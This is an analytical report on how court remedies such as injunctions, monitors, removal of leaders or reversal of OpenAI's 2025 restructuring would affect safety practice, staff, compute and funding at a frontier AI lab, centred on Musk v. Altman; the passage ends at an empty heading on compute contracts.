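# What court-ordered restructuring or removal of leaders at a frontier AI lab would do to safety

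## What courts can order, and how an order reaches safety work

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's DeepMind. Within the few legal limits that exist so far, a lab decides for itself how hard to test a model before release and when to hold one back. If someone sues, a judge can tell the company what it must or must not do while leaving its owners and managers in place (a conduct remedy), or can change who owns, controls or runs it (a structural remedy). As of December 2026, no court has imposed a structural remedy on a frontier lab. Predictions of how one would affect safety therefore have to draw on what plaintiffs have requested, on near misses, and on other industries where judges have restructured or supervised an organisation.

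A court came closest to issuing such an order in March 2025. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, had asked a federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to stop the company's for-profit arm from leaving the control of its nonprofit parent before trial. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge strongly indicated she would be inclined to block the change if Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, meaning property that its holder must use for a stated charitable purpose. She called that question a toss-up, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, and refused the request. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and she dismissed the claims, as AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* records. Because the case ended on timing, it is not known what she would have ordered if Musk had won.

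### OpenAI's structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. It moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into that subsidiary, according to the January 2026 order in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*. Since the recapitalisation of October 2025, the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation and the business has been run by OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that must pursue a stated mission as well as returns. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the stakes at closing as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for other investors and current and former employees. The Foundation controls the Group through its sole power to appoint directors and replace them at any time, not through its shares. The two boards largely overlap, and the chief executive, Sam Altman,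 sits on both. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practice across the whole organisation. Its chair, Zico Kolter, votes on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the Group's. Since then, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) has reported investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, so the 2025 percentages are probably somewhat too high by now. The Foundation's own holding, including its rights to further shares, was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

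### The orders, from mildest to most severe

An injunction is an order to do or stop doing something, and a company that disobeys faces penalties for contempt of court. The company's managers stay in place and decide everything the order leaves open. The order ends on a date the judge sets, or when the judge lifts it. Google's advertising case is a recent example. Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had unlawfully monopolised markets in advertising technology. The remedy that followed in September 2026 runs for six years, applies worldwide and requires Google's ad exchange, AdX, to send real-time bids to competing ad servers, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals*.

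An injunction can constrain a lab more than its ranking among the milder remedies suggests. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, Musk (2026) asked for a permanent injunction that would have put any product release related to OpenAI's founding commitments under the judge's continuing authority. The judge would have had a say in those releases for as long as the company existed.

A judge who doubts that a company will report honestly on itself can go further and appoint a monitor, an outsider who reads the company's files and reports on its compliance while its managers keep making the decisions. Monitors are often appointed through a consent decree, a settlement that the court adopts as its own order. They serve until their term ends or the judge accepts that the company has done what it promised. Musk cites the J. Paul Getty Trust, where an independent overseer monitored operations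 after financial misconduct by the trust's head.

Removing directors or officers is the mildest structural remedy because it changes only who is in charge. The order takes effect once, and nothing continues afterwards except a ban on the person's return, if the court adds one. The remaining board, or whoever has the right to appoint, normally chooses the successor, so a board loyal to the ousted chief executive could immediately install a close ally. California judges have removed charity directors before. Musk cites two veterans' organisations, one where removal followed a jury verdict in 2018 and one where it came through a settlement in 2013, but neither resembled a research laboratory backed by hundreds of billions of dollars.

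Divestiture is the forced sale or separation of a business or shareholding. Decisions pass to the buyer or the newly independent company, and the order has no further effect once the sale closes. In 1990 the Supreme Court called the remedy "simple, relatively easy to administer, and sure", a line that Musk's lawyers quoted with approval. Trial judges have been more cautious. The Department of Justice and 17 states wanted Google to part with both AdX and its ad server for publishers (Montoya, 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*). Judge Brinkema rejected every structural proposal in a two-page order, according to PPC Land. The European Commission had concluded that only a sale of part of the business would remedy the same conduct (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). Judges will probably be more reluctant to split up a lab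 than to separate an ad exchange, because a lab's researchers, chips and models are shared across everything the company does.

Musk's notice also relies on cases in which courts unwound mergers, including one where the private plaintiff sued four years after the deal closed. These cases are only partly comparable, because merged businesses once operated separately and can perhaps do so again. OpenAI's for-profit arm grew up inside the organisation that a court would have to separate it from or fold it back into.

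A court can appoint a receiver, who replaces the managers of all or part of an organisation and answers to the judge. The receivership lasts until the judge hands control back to managers, usually different ones, or until the receiver has sold the assets. In the meantime, the receiver makes every decision about a model that a chief executive would otherwise make, and the court may well have chosen the receiver for experience with insolvent companies.

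Dissolution ends the organisation. Someone pays its debts and distributes the remaining assets under court supervision. If the organisation is a charity, those assets must go to other charitable uses. A lab's remaining assets would include its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These would still work after the lab was dissolved, so the models' safety would depend on whoever received them.

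### Who may ask for them

**Charity law** gives courts the widest choice of orders, but among the leading labs it applies only to OpenAI, which a charity controls. Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code*, allows suits to stop, correct, recover damages for or otherwise remedy a breach of a charitable trust. The charity may sue, as may its directors and officers, anyone with a property or contractual interest in the trust's assets, the state's Attorney General, and anyone the Attorney General authorises. Judge Gonzalez Rogers, following a modern trend in trust law, also allowed donors to sue when she let Musk's claim go forward.

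The Attorney General is the most important of these, and also the busiest. The California Attorney General (2022) reports in a brief that the office supervises well over 100,000 organisations. That load is one reason for letting others sue. In *Turner v. Victoria*, a case about a San Diego foundation, Guerrero (2023) held for the California Supreme Court that a director who sues fellow directors may continue the suit after losing her seat. Debra Turner had sued four directors, who then re-elected one another and left her out. If the court had decided otherwise, any board could have ended such a case by not re-electing the director who brought it.

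*Corporations Code section 5223* (Public.Law) allows a court to remove a charity's director for fraud, dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of certain duties, and to bar the director from re-election for a time. Another director, a set number of members, or the Attorney General can bring the suit. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so a suit to remove one of its directors might have to rest on Delaware law, or on a court's general powers over charitable trusts, instead of this section.

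Charity law also limits when a court can cancel a lab's contracts for computing power. Under section 5142, a court may cancel or block a contract only if all the parties to it are before the court, none of them paid in good faith without knowing of the trust's restrictions, and the result is fair. A cloud supplier that knew nothing of any promise to donors could therefore expect its contract to survive. An attorney general can also achieve much without a lawsuit. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced safety concessions that the office had obtained by negotiation.

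The federal government, the states, and private parties harmed by a monopoly or merger can sue under **antitrust law**. Divestiture orders usually come from these cases, but the judge's task is to restore competition, and the judge considers the effect on safety late, if at all. **Consumer protection law** lets state attorneys general, and some local prosecutors in California, act against misleading statements, such as a false claim about how a lab tests its models. The same officials can sue over a **public nuisance**, which is a condition that endangers or obstructs the public, and ask the court to order an end to it (abatement). Consumer protection and public nuisance suits are more likely to lead to injunctions and monitors than to a change of ownership.

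**Corporate law** gives the right to sue to directors and shareholders. In an ordinary California company, holders of 10% of any class of shares can ask a court to remove a director for fraud or gross abuse, according to *Corporations Code section 304* (Public.Law). OpenAI Group comes under Delaware law instead, where holders of 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares may sue to enforce the directors' duty to weigh the mission against profit. Once the shares trade on an exchange, a holding worth $2 million is enough. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026). Going public would extend the right to sue from a few very large investors to many with smaller holdings.

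California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act do not give regulators the power to dismiss a chief executive or force a sale. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines for those that do not. The EU AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and restrict its availability on the market, as well as fine its provider. These rules apply in advance to every developer above a certain size, whereas a court order binds one company, normally after a finding of wrongdoing or a settlement, and the judge can tailor it to the case.

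### What safety work needs

Safety work at a lab includes testing new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a weapon, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving their testers. Staff also build the contained environments where models run during tests, monitor what the models do there, and protect the weights from theft. They research alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. Someone also has to decide, based on this work, whether to delay or stop a release.

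Safety work requires specialists, who are scarce and whom every rival lab wants to hire. It also requires compute, the chips and data centres on which models train and run, because a serious test may mean running a model thousands of times on hardware that could otherwise serve paying customers. Testers need access to unreleased models early enough for the lab to act on their findings. Finally, a person or committee needs the authority to block a launch without being overruled.

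Court orders affect some of these needs more than others. An injunction or a monitor mainly affects authority, because a lab about to launch a model will find it harder to drop a promise to test first if doing so is contempt of court. But a monitor needs technical staff and access to the unreleased model to judge the quality of a test, and lawyers do not routinely ask for either. Removing leaders affects authority directly, for better or worse. Unwinding a company's structure affects money first, and compute as a result.

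OpenAI's safety testers work for its for-profit company, OpenAI Group, but the Safety and Security Committee that oversees their work belongs to a separate legal entity, the OpenAI Foundation. If an order removed the Foundation's board but left OpenAI Group's managers in place, OpenAI might lose the overseers and keep the executives most eager to release products. A plaintiff concerned about safety would have to ask for something more specific than new leadership.

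### Four channels

An order affects safety through four channels: safety practice, staff retention, compute access and competition. Changes in any of them can improve or worsen safety.

An order could strengthen safety practice, meaning what the lab actually does with its models, by making voluntary commitments binding. A tester who objects to a launch could then cite a legal obligation rather than just company policy. But an order could also narrow safety work. Employees under a court's supervision tend to do what the order lists, because that is what the monitor checks. The dangers change with every model, so a checklist that a judge approved two years earlier could be outdated. A company in litigation also has reason to discourage frank memos about what might go wrong.

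If an order removed a leader whom safety researchers distrusted, some staff who would have left might stay, and some who had left might return. But many employees are loyal to the leader, and many own shares whose value an order could cut. If they resign together, the lab loses the people who know how its models behave, and a rival hires them but may not give them the same work.

A court could in principle reserve part of a lab's chips for safety testing. A lab that could afford less hardware might also train new models more slowly, giving its testers more time with each one. But when chips run short, safety teams may lose their share first because their work brings in no revenue. Legal trouble can also threaten a lab's financing without cancelling any contract. Bloomberg reports that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion investment depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological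 milestone, so an order that delayed a listing could put that money in doubt.

Competition is the hardest channel to predict because it depends on companies that are not parties to the case. Rival labs might tighten their practices to avoid being sued next, and a pause at one leading lab might reduce the pressure on the others to hurry. They might instead take that lab's customers, and whether this makes the world safer depends on how careful they are. The judge would probably have heard very little evidence about that.

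## Musk v. OpenAI: the request to remove Altman and unwind the company

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, then sued in federal court that August. He had put $38 million into the organisation in its early years, and he accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of shifting it towards making money without his knowledge, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Of his 26 original claims, four against OpenAI were still set for trial in early April 2026: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud and constructive fraud (misleading someone to whom one owes a duty, even without meaning to). Musk dropped the two fraud claims shortly before the trial opened, so only breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment went before the jury. Microsoft faced a claim of aiding the breach of trust.

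Musk also tried to sue in the name of the state. California's Attorney General can authorise a private person, called a relator, to do that. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, applied for this permission, and the office refused in April 2025. MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) quotes the office's letter: "It appears, however, that Musk seeks the charitable assets for his own use." The office also wrote that a relator normally has no personal stake in the outcome. In June it declined to reconsider, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

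The office's suspicion looked well founded in January 2026, when Musk told the court that if he won, he wanted the OpenAI nonprofit to pay him more than $100 billion. His expert, Paul Wazzan, had calculated the amount by multiplying the value of the for-profit business by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the fraction of the nonprofit's value that Wazzan credited to Musk's contributions. An award that large would have taken much of the wealth of the charity that Musk said he was defending.

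On 7 April 2026, less than three weeks before trial, Musk dropped that demand. He now wanted nothing for himself and asked for five orders:

1. A permanent injunction holding the nonprofit and any for-profit subsidiary or successor to OpenAI's founding commitments, which he listed as "safety-first AI development", open research and the broad benefit of humanity. Future releases, fundraising and corporate deals that touched on those commitments would stay under the court's jurisdiction.
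2. The removal of Altman from the nonprofit's board, and of Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit.
3. Disgorgement by the two men, who would hand the charity their equity and any other personal gains from the for-profit business.
4. Wider disgorgement of whatever else had been diverted from the charity, including Microsoft's gains.
5. Reversal of the for-profit conversion, so that OpenAI would again operate as a public charity.

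### OpenAI's reply and the dispute over standing

OpenAI (2026) answered on 10 April, and much of its reply concerned timing. The period for gathering evidence had closed before January, and as recently as 13 March Musk's lawyer had agreed with the judge that Musk sought the same remedy on all four claims. In Musk's favor, the January notice included a line reserving the right to seek an injunction later, but OpenAI dismissed it as boilerplate.

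Musk asked for removal three weeks before trial, so neither side will have prepared a case about it. The lack of evidence for removing anyone, which OpenAI described as "no evidence at all," therefore has more to do with how Musk ran his lawsuit than with how Altman ran OpenAI. A plaintiff who asked for removal at the outset could try to provide such evidence.

The objection on standing was harder to answer. Section 5223 allows only fellow directors, members and the Attorney General to sue to remove a charity's director, and Musk was only a former donor and former director. OpenAI also pointed out that the Attorney General had brought both veterans' charity cases that Musk cited. Those cases show that a California court can remove a charity's directors, but not that it can do so at a donor's request.

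Musk's other precedents help him only a little. The plaintiff in *L.B. Research v. UCLA Foundation* (2005) was a donor, but he wanted a foundation to honour the terms of a single endowment, a much smaller request than replacing its leaders. Two of the three merger cases Musk cited had private plaintiffs, and the State of California brought the third. In one of those two, *Saint Alphonsus v. St. Luke's* (2015), an appeals court upheld a divestiture, and the plaintiffs included a rival hospital, the federal government and the state of Idaho. But Congress gave private parties the right to seek injunctions under antitrust law, while California's legislature allows only a short list of people to seek the removal of a charity's director.

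Section 5223 may not settle the matter, though, because it may not apply to a Delaware nonprofit like OpenAI's and it concerns directors, while Musk also wanted to remove two officers of a for-profit company. He relied instead on section 5142, the broader provision on breaches of a charitable trust. Judges usually apply the more specific statute when two overlap, so OpenAI probably had the stronger argument, at least on Altman's board seat.

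OpenAI's objection to the new money claims is less convincing. The judge had already ruled that Musk could not bring derivative claims for the nonprofit, meaning claims on its behalf for harm done to it. OpenAI argued that a demand to return money to the nonprofit was derivative by definition. But the judge had also allowed Musk, as a donor, to sue for breach of charitable trust. The natural remedy for that breach is to return the property to the trust, and a donor's right to sue would achieve very little if the donor could not ask for this.

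In 2025 the Attorney General's office refused to let Musk sue on the state's behalf because he seemed to want the assets for himself, and in 2026 OpenAI argued that he had no standing because he did not want them for himself. Each position is defensible, but together they leave a donor with almost no way to change a charity's leaders except by persuading the Attorney General to act.

OpenAI's remaining objections were about the court's role. It argued that the injunction would have a federal judge in California policing business decisions "without endpoint or any workable limiting principle". It also argued that the injunction would displace the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had reviewed the restructuring for over a year before approving it and who still supervise the nonprofit. When Musk tried to block an earlier version of the plan in 2024, he argued in part that the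 two attorneys general had not approved it.

Musk's team had since treated the final, 2025 version of the restructuring as a side issue. David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, testified that his "concern is not this [2025] transaction itself" but earlier restructurings, and Musk's trial lawyer told the judge that the attorneys general had nothing to do with the issues in the case. After that, it would have been hard for Musk to make reversing the 2025 transaction his main request. The attorneys general's approvals protect Altman and Brockman less than they protect the transaction, because accepting the 2025 terms doesn't settle whether the two men misled donors years earlier.

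### The verdict and the promised appeal

At a hearing on 17 April, Judge Gonzalez Rogers criticised both sides' changing positions and doubted whether she had the authority to grant what Musk requested (Atkins, 2026, *'Constantly Shifting'*). She did not have to resolve that doubt before trial, because a jury would first consider whether the defendants were liable. She would then decide on any injunction, removal or unwinding.

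The trial opened at the end of April and included little discussion of the dangers of AI. One of Musk's witnesses was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI. When Musk's lawyer asked what Russell could discuss, the judge replied that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial.

On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, as OPB reported. OpenAI's lawyers had tried to show that any harm Musk complained of happened before 2021, according to The American Bazaar. The verdict form, reproduced by The Decoder (2026), shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits and did not rule on his allegations.

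Musk lost because he sued too late, so the verdict does not establish whether his claims against Altman and Brockman were true. Nor did anyone have to consider whether replacing them would make OpenAI's models safer. California's Attorney General might still be able to sue, because state law gives that office ten years to bring a case over a charitable trust. But the office negotiated and approved OpenAI's present structure, so it has little reason to challenge it.

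Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and wrote that he would be "filing an appeal with the Ninth Circuit", the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Press reports from May don't mention a filing, so the status of the appeal is uncertain. A notice of appeal from July 2026 is part of a different case, a trade-secrets suit against OpenAI by Musk's AI company, xAI, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

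If Musk appealed and won on the time limit, he would most likely get a new trial. He would still have to prove his allegations and then persuade the judge that she had the power she doubted in April. By then, the structure he wants to reverse would be several years old.

### What each order would change inside OpenAI

The injunction would change how OpenAI approves releases. Before each launch, lawyers would have to decide whether the model touched on the founding commitments, and a frontier model nearly always would. The company would probably keep fuller records of its tests and its reasons for going ahead, in case it had to defend the decision in court. Testers might gain some influence as a result, but so would the lawyers, who know less about the models.

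In a private lawsuit, the plaintiff is normally the one who goes back to court when a defendant disobeys an order. Musk could therefore have challenged one OpenAI release after another and asked to see internal evidence about unreleased models. The lawyers who signed his notice also represented xAI. A judge can restrict who sees confidential documents, but Musk would still have decided when to complain, and even a weak complaint might delay a competitor's launch.

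Removal would have changed less than it first seems. Musk asked for Altman to be removed from the nonprofit's board and from his post as an officer of the for-profit, OpenAI Group, but not from OpenAI Group's board, where Altman sits. Read literally, the order would have left Altman as one of the directors supervising his successor. The notice did not ask for a ban on reappointing either man or suggest who should replace them.

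If the court had removed Altman, the nonprofit's remaining directors would have filled his board seat, and OpenAI Group's board, made up largely of the same people, would have appointed the new chief executive. These directors had approved the 2025 restructuring and kept Altman in his job, so they would probably have chosen an insider with a similar strategy. In that case the testing teams would have kept their budgets and their place in the release process, and the effect on safety would have been slight. A new chief executive with less personal authority than Altman might have deferred more to the Safety and Security Committee, but could also have found it harder to tell investors that a profitable model had to wait.

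A court could go further and require the Attorney General's approval for each appointment, or require directors with experience testing AI systems. It could direct such an order at the nonprofit, which was a defendant and can replace OpenAI Group's directors. But an order cannot make employees accept a new leader. When the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, he returned within days.

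**Disgorgement by Altman and Brockman** would affect safety practice only through incentives, if at all, because an executive with no stake in the company has less to gain from an early launch. Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI, so if that was accurate, the order would have taken more from Brockman. It would also have covered profits from self-dealing, meaning deals in which either man was on both sides. But their successors would presumably receive shares as usual and have the same incentive to launch early, unless the court also changed how OpenAI pays its executives.

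The wider disgorgement is difficult to assess because Musk did not say whose gains he meant, apart from Microsoft's. OpenAI asked in its reply, "What transactions? What assets?" It also noted that Wazzan had calculated no wrongful gains for the vehicle through which employees hold their interests. If the order covered employees, a safety researcher might wait months to learn whether they had lost years of pay in shares, while rival labs offered them jobs. A judge could avoid this by exempting staff who had no part in the restructuring. The money recovered would go to the nonprofit, which could spend it on safety research. OpenAI's own testers would not get more time with an unreleased model unless the nonprofit's directors also insisted on it.

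**Reversing the conversion** could mean two different things. A court might only undo the October 2025 transaction. OpenAI would then return to its previous arrangement, in which the nonprofit controlled a company that capped investors' returns. The safety testers worked for the for-profit side then and still do. This would matter a good deal to investors, but it wouldn't necessarily change anyone's job in testing or approving models.

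A court might instead restore the structure OpenAI had before 2019, when it had no for-profit subsidiary. Musk's phrase "bona fide public charity" suggests this, although the injunction he sought allowed for "any for-profit subsidiary". The staff, the models and the authority to release them would belong to one charity, whose directors would have no shareholders to consider. Of Musk's requests, this would most strengthen the people who want to delay a launch. It would also prevent OpenAI from selling shares to pay for computing power. The possibility of a reversal had already created uncertainty about the company's plans to go public, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces IPO Challenges Even After Court Victory Over Musk* (2026).

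Either version could undo a useful safeguard. The terms that the attorneys general negotiated in 2025 confirm that the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when a model is within the company's own risk limits. A judge who cancelled the transaction would have to write that power into the new order, or it might be lost.

### Can a court enforce "safety-first"?

Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids or requires, without referring to another document. An order that only told OpenAI to honour its "original charter commitments", as Musk put it, would fail that test. It is also unclear which document he meant, since OpenAI's founding certificate dates from 2015 and the document it calls its Charter came out in April 2018, two months after Musk had left the board.

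The 2018 Charter is the more specific of the two about safety, but it still would not be easy to enforce. In it, OpenAI promises, for instance, to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building human-level general AI before OpenAI does. To enforce this, a judge would have to decide whether Anthropic or Google fitted that description and how close they were.

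A judge would also find more ordinary disputes hard to decide. Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Its testers have had two weeks with the model and want another month. Its managers reply that a rival has just released something similar, and that companies need the new model now to find and fix their own flaws before attackers exploit them. Both groups can honestly say that they are putting safety first. The judge would hear from experts on each side but have no settled professional standard for assessing their testimony.

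Federal judges generally don't hold a party in contempt when there is a fair ground of doubt about whether the order covered the party's conduct. If an order said only "safety-first", there would be such doubt in nearly every serious dispute with OpenAI. The order would cover a launch with no testing, but California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The judge might try to remove the doubt by ruling on each release, but would then be making the decisions that OpenAI said a court could not make.

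An order about procedure would be easier to enforce. It could forbid OpenAI to release a new frontier model until outside testers had had access to it for a minimum number of weeks and the Safety and Security Committee had approved the launch in writing. It could also protect any employee who told the court about a skipped test. A judge could check compliance without knowing how a language model works. But the committee could approve every launch, so the order's effect would depend heavily on who sat on the committee, which Musk's request did not address.

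### Open research and security

Musk wanted the same injunction to enforce a commitment to open research, which can conflict with safety. If OpenAI published the weights of its strongest models, anyone could copy them and train away their safeguards, and a court could not later recall the copies. OpenAI could be accused of breaking the safety promise if it published a model and the openness promise if it didn't, and Musk did not specify in his notice which should prevail.

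OpenAI's early documents give Musk limited support. In its 2015 certificate, OpenAI said it would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable", and in its 2018 Charter it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it publishes. In a January 2016 email, which OpenAI released after the first lawsuit, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk it would be fine not to share the science as the technology advanced, and Musk replied, "Yup."

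Secrecy also has commercial advantages, and a company can easily present it as caution. The consumer group Public Citizen drew on Musk's suit when it urged California to investigate OpenAI. Its *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* cites as one sign of this that the company stopped describing in detail how it trains its models. When OpenAI withheld such details about GPT-4 in 2023, it gave both competition and safety as reasons. A judge would have trouble telling which reason mattered more.

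A narrower duty would avoid most of this difficulty. A court could order OpenAI to publish its safety test results and methods, but let it withhold weights, training details and, until the flaw was fixed, any finding that would help an attacker. Other labs and outside researchers could then check the work. The broader duty that Musk requested would also have been useful to xAI. Musk said in court that xAI had "partly" trained its Grok models on the output of OpenAI's models.

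### Accountability, and a plaintiff who owns a competitor

The argument for removing Altman and Brockman does not depend on Musk's motives. A charity has no shareholders who can vote out its directors, and OpenAI's directors choose their own successors. If its leaders can raise money on a promise about safety, break the promise and keep their positions, they risk nothing by making such promises. Removing them would show leaders of other labs who have made similar promises that they too could lose their positions for breaking them.

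People with no competing business have shared at least part of this concern. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in the case, and one of them called Altman a person of low integrity. The same month, a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's Attorney General to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) says the petition rested on "serious misconceptions", but ten days before sending the response, the company had given up its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Musk's lawsuit was one of several sources of pressure, so it is hard to say how much it contributed to that decision.

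OpenAI has always maintained that Musk was attacking a rival. The day before he filed his five requests, it asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reported. Its letter accused him of repeatedly trying to take control of the nonprofit for personal gain. Musk had proposed in early 2018 that he take charge of OpenAI or merge it into Tesla, his car company. His decision to give any money he won to the charity doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because xAI would still benefit from a weakened OpenAI.

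Musk's position as a competitor is a weak defence against the allegations, because a competitor can be right, and few people without a competitor's money could have kept such a case going for two years. It is a much better argument about what the order should contain. If the judge had found against OpenAI, she could have put an independent monitor or the Attorney General in charge of enforcement, and kept Musk and xAI away from anything confidential. Musk's notice cited the overseer at the Getty Trust as a precedent, but none of his five requests included an overseer.

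## What unwinding OpenAI would do to its funding, compute and rivals

If Musk had sued in time and Judge Gonzalez Rogers had reversed the October 2025 recapitalisation in the summer of 2026, ChatGPT would have kept working much as before at first. OpenAI would have appealed and asked for a stay, and its suppliers would have had no immediate reason to cut off service. The danger would have been to its funding. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion in revenue, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Investors cover the difference, and an order that changed what they owned would have made them hesitate to invest more.

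During the trial, Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) called the case an existential threat to OpenAI. That may be true if OpenAI had to become the pre-2019 charity again. The narrower reversal would only restore the capped-profit company, and investors had already agreed in writing what they would pay for that.

### What investors would own

On 31 March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the first $10 billion was due in April. The second payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI changed how it divided profits among its investors and the nonprofit by the end of the year (or, in some circumstances, early 2026). If OpenAI missed the deadline, the second payment would be $10 billion, reducing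 the total to $20 billion. Fortune (2025) reported, from an unnamed source, that OpenAI could then have looked for other investors to make up the difference.

These terms are the best available measure of what the restructuring was worth to investors. SoftBank was willing to put a very large sum into the old structure, but the $20 billion that depended on the restructuring was about as much as the gap between OpenAI's spending and its revenue that year.

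OpenAI met the deadline, and SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion on 26 December, raising its stake to about 11%, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). The March announcement covers a missed deadline but lists no refund if a court reverses a completed restructuring, although the full contract might. OpenAI would find a refund hard to pay anyway, because it raises money to spend it. A judge would more likely have given investors an equivalent interest in a company with OpenAI's earlier structure.

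That interest would be worth less. SoftBank's original rights became preferred shares only after the restructuring, and holders of those shares are entitled to be repaid before ordinary shareholders if the company is wound up. A reversal could have removed this protection just when investors had most reason to want it. The cap on returns might have mattered less than it sounds. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and said it expected lower caps for later ones. The investors who joined in February 2026 did so at a valuation of $730 billion before their own money went in, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), and few of them can have expected even a tenfold return.

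A court also probably could not have interfered with most of these shares. SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon were not parties to Musk's case, and they could have claimed section 5142's protection for good-faith buyers. Musk's lawyers would have replied that every investor in 2026 had heard of the lawsuit, but an investor can know that someone alleges a restriction without knowing that one exists. Microsoft was more exposed because it was a defendant and had invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. The most likely result would have been a long negotiation in which the outside investors kept something close to what they had bought, and put in very little new money until it was over.

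### Staff shares

Many OpenAI employees have most of their wealth in the company. Before the recapitalisation, employees held "profit participation units", which are claims on future profits without ownership. Reversing the recapitalisation would presumably have turned their shares back into units.

Staff could sell their units for large sums under the old structure. In early October 2025, a few weeks before the recapitalisation, CNBC reported that current and former employees had sold $6.6 billion of their holdings to investors at a valuation of $500 billion. But the buyers knew that a conversion was close, and they would have paid less for the same units if a court had ruled it out.

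Delay would probably have hurt employees more than the change of legal form. A company can't easily run a share sale while judges are deciding what its shares are, and an appeal can take a year or more. An employee with a mortgage application or a tax bill might not be able to wait that long. Anthropic, which has gone public, can offer recruits shares they can sell on an exchange.

Some safety staff might have stayed anyway because they preferred a company with weaker duties to shareholders, but there is no good evidence on how many. Musk's notice proposed no measures to limit resignations, but a judge worried about them could have ordered shares exchanged for units at a fixed rate and allowed one sale during the appeal, at a price set by an independent valuer.

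### The listing, and money that depends on it

A reversal would also have prevented a stock market listing for a while, since a company has to tell the public exactly what its shares represent. That could have delayed the $35 billion that Amazon has promised to invest if OpenAI lists or a milestone is met. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, states that the money is to buy preferred stock in OpenAI Group PBC. Amazon may buy sooner, and the commitment lapses at the end of 2028, or earlier in some circumstances.

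If a court dissolved OpenAI Group, the stock that Amazon promised to buy would no longer exist. GeekWire points out that the public copy of the filing omits the events that end Amazon's obligation, so it is unclear whether Amazon could then withdraw. The milestones are also secret.

OpenAI has since postponed the listing voluntarily. In September 2026, Altman ruled out going public that year, citing safety and alignment work as one reason (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The company now plans to list in 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

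Private money has become harder to find in the meantime. By early November OpenAI had reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). In December Landymore (2026, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*) relayed a Financial Times report that the company was struggling to close a $20 billion round after first aiming for $30 billion. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion. At that rate $20 billion would last a little over four months, though such losses usually include some non-cash expenses.

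The effect of a court order would therefore depend on its date. In spring 2026, when OpenAI had just raised $122 billion, it could perhaps have withstood a six-month freeze on new investment. By the end of the year, the same freeze would have forced it to cut spending, most of which goes to compute.

### The contracts that supply compute

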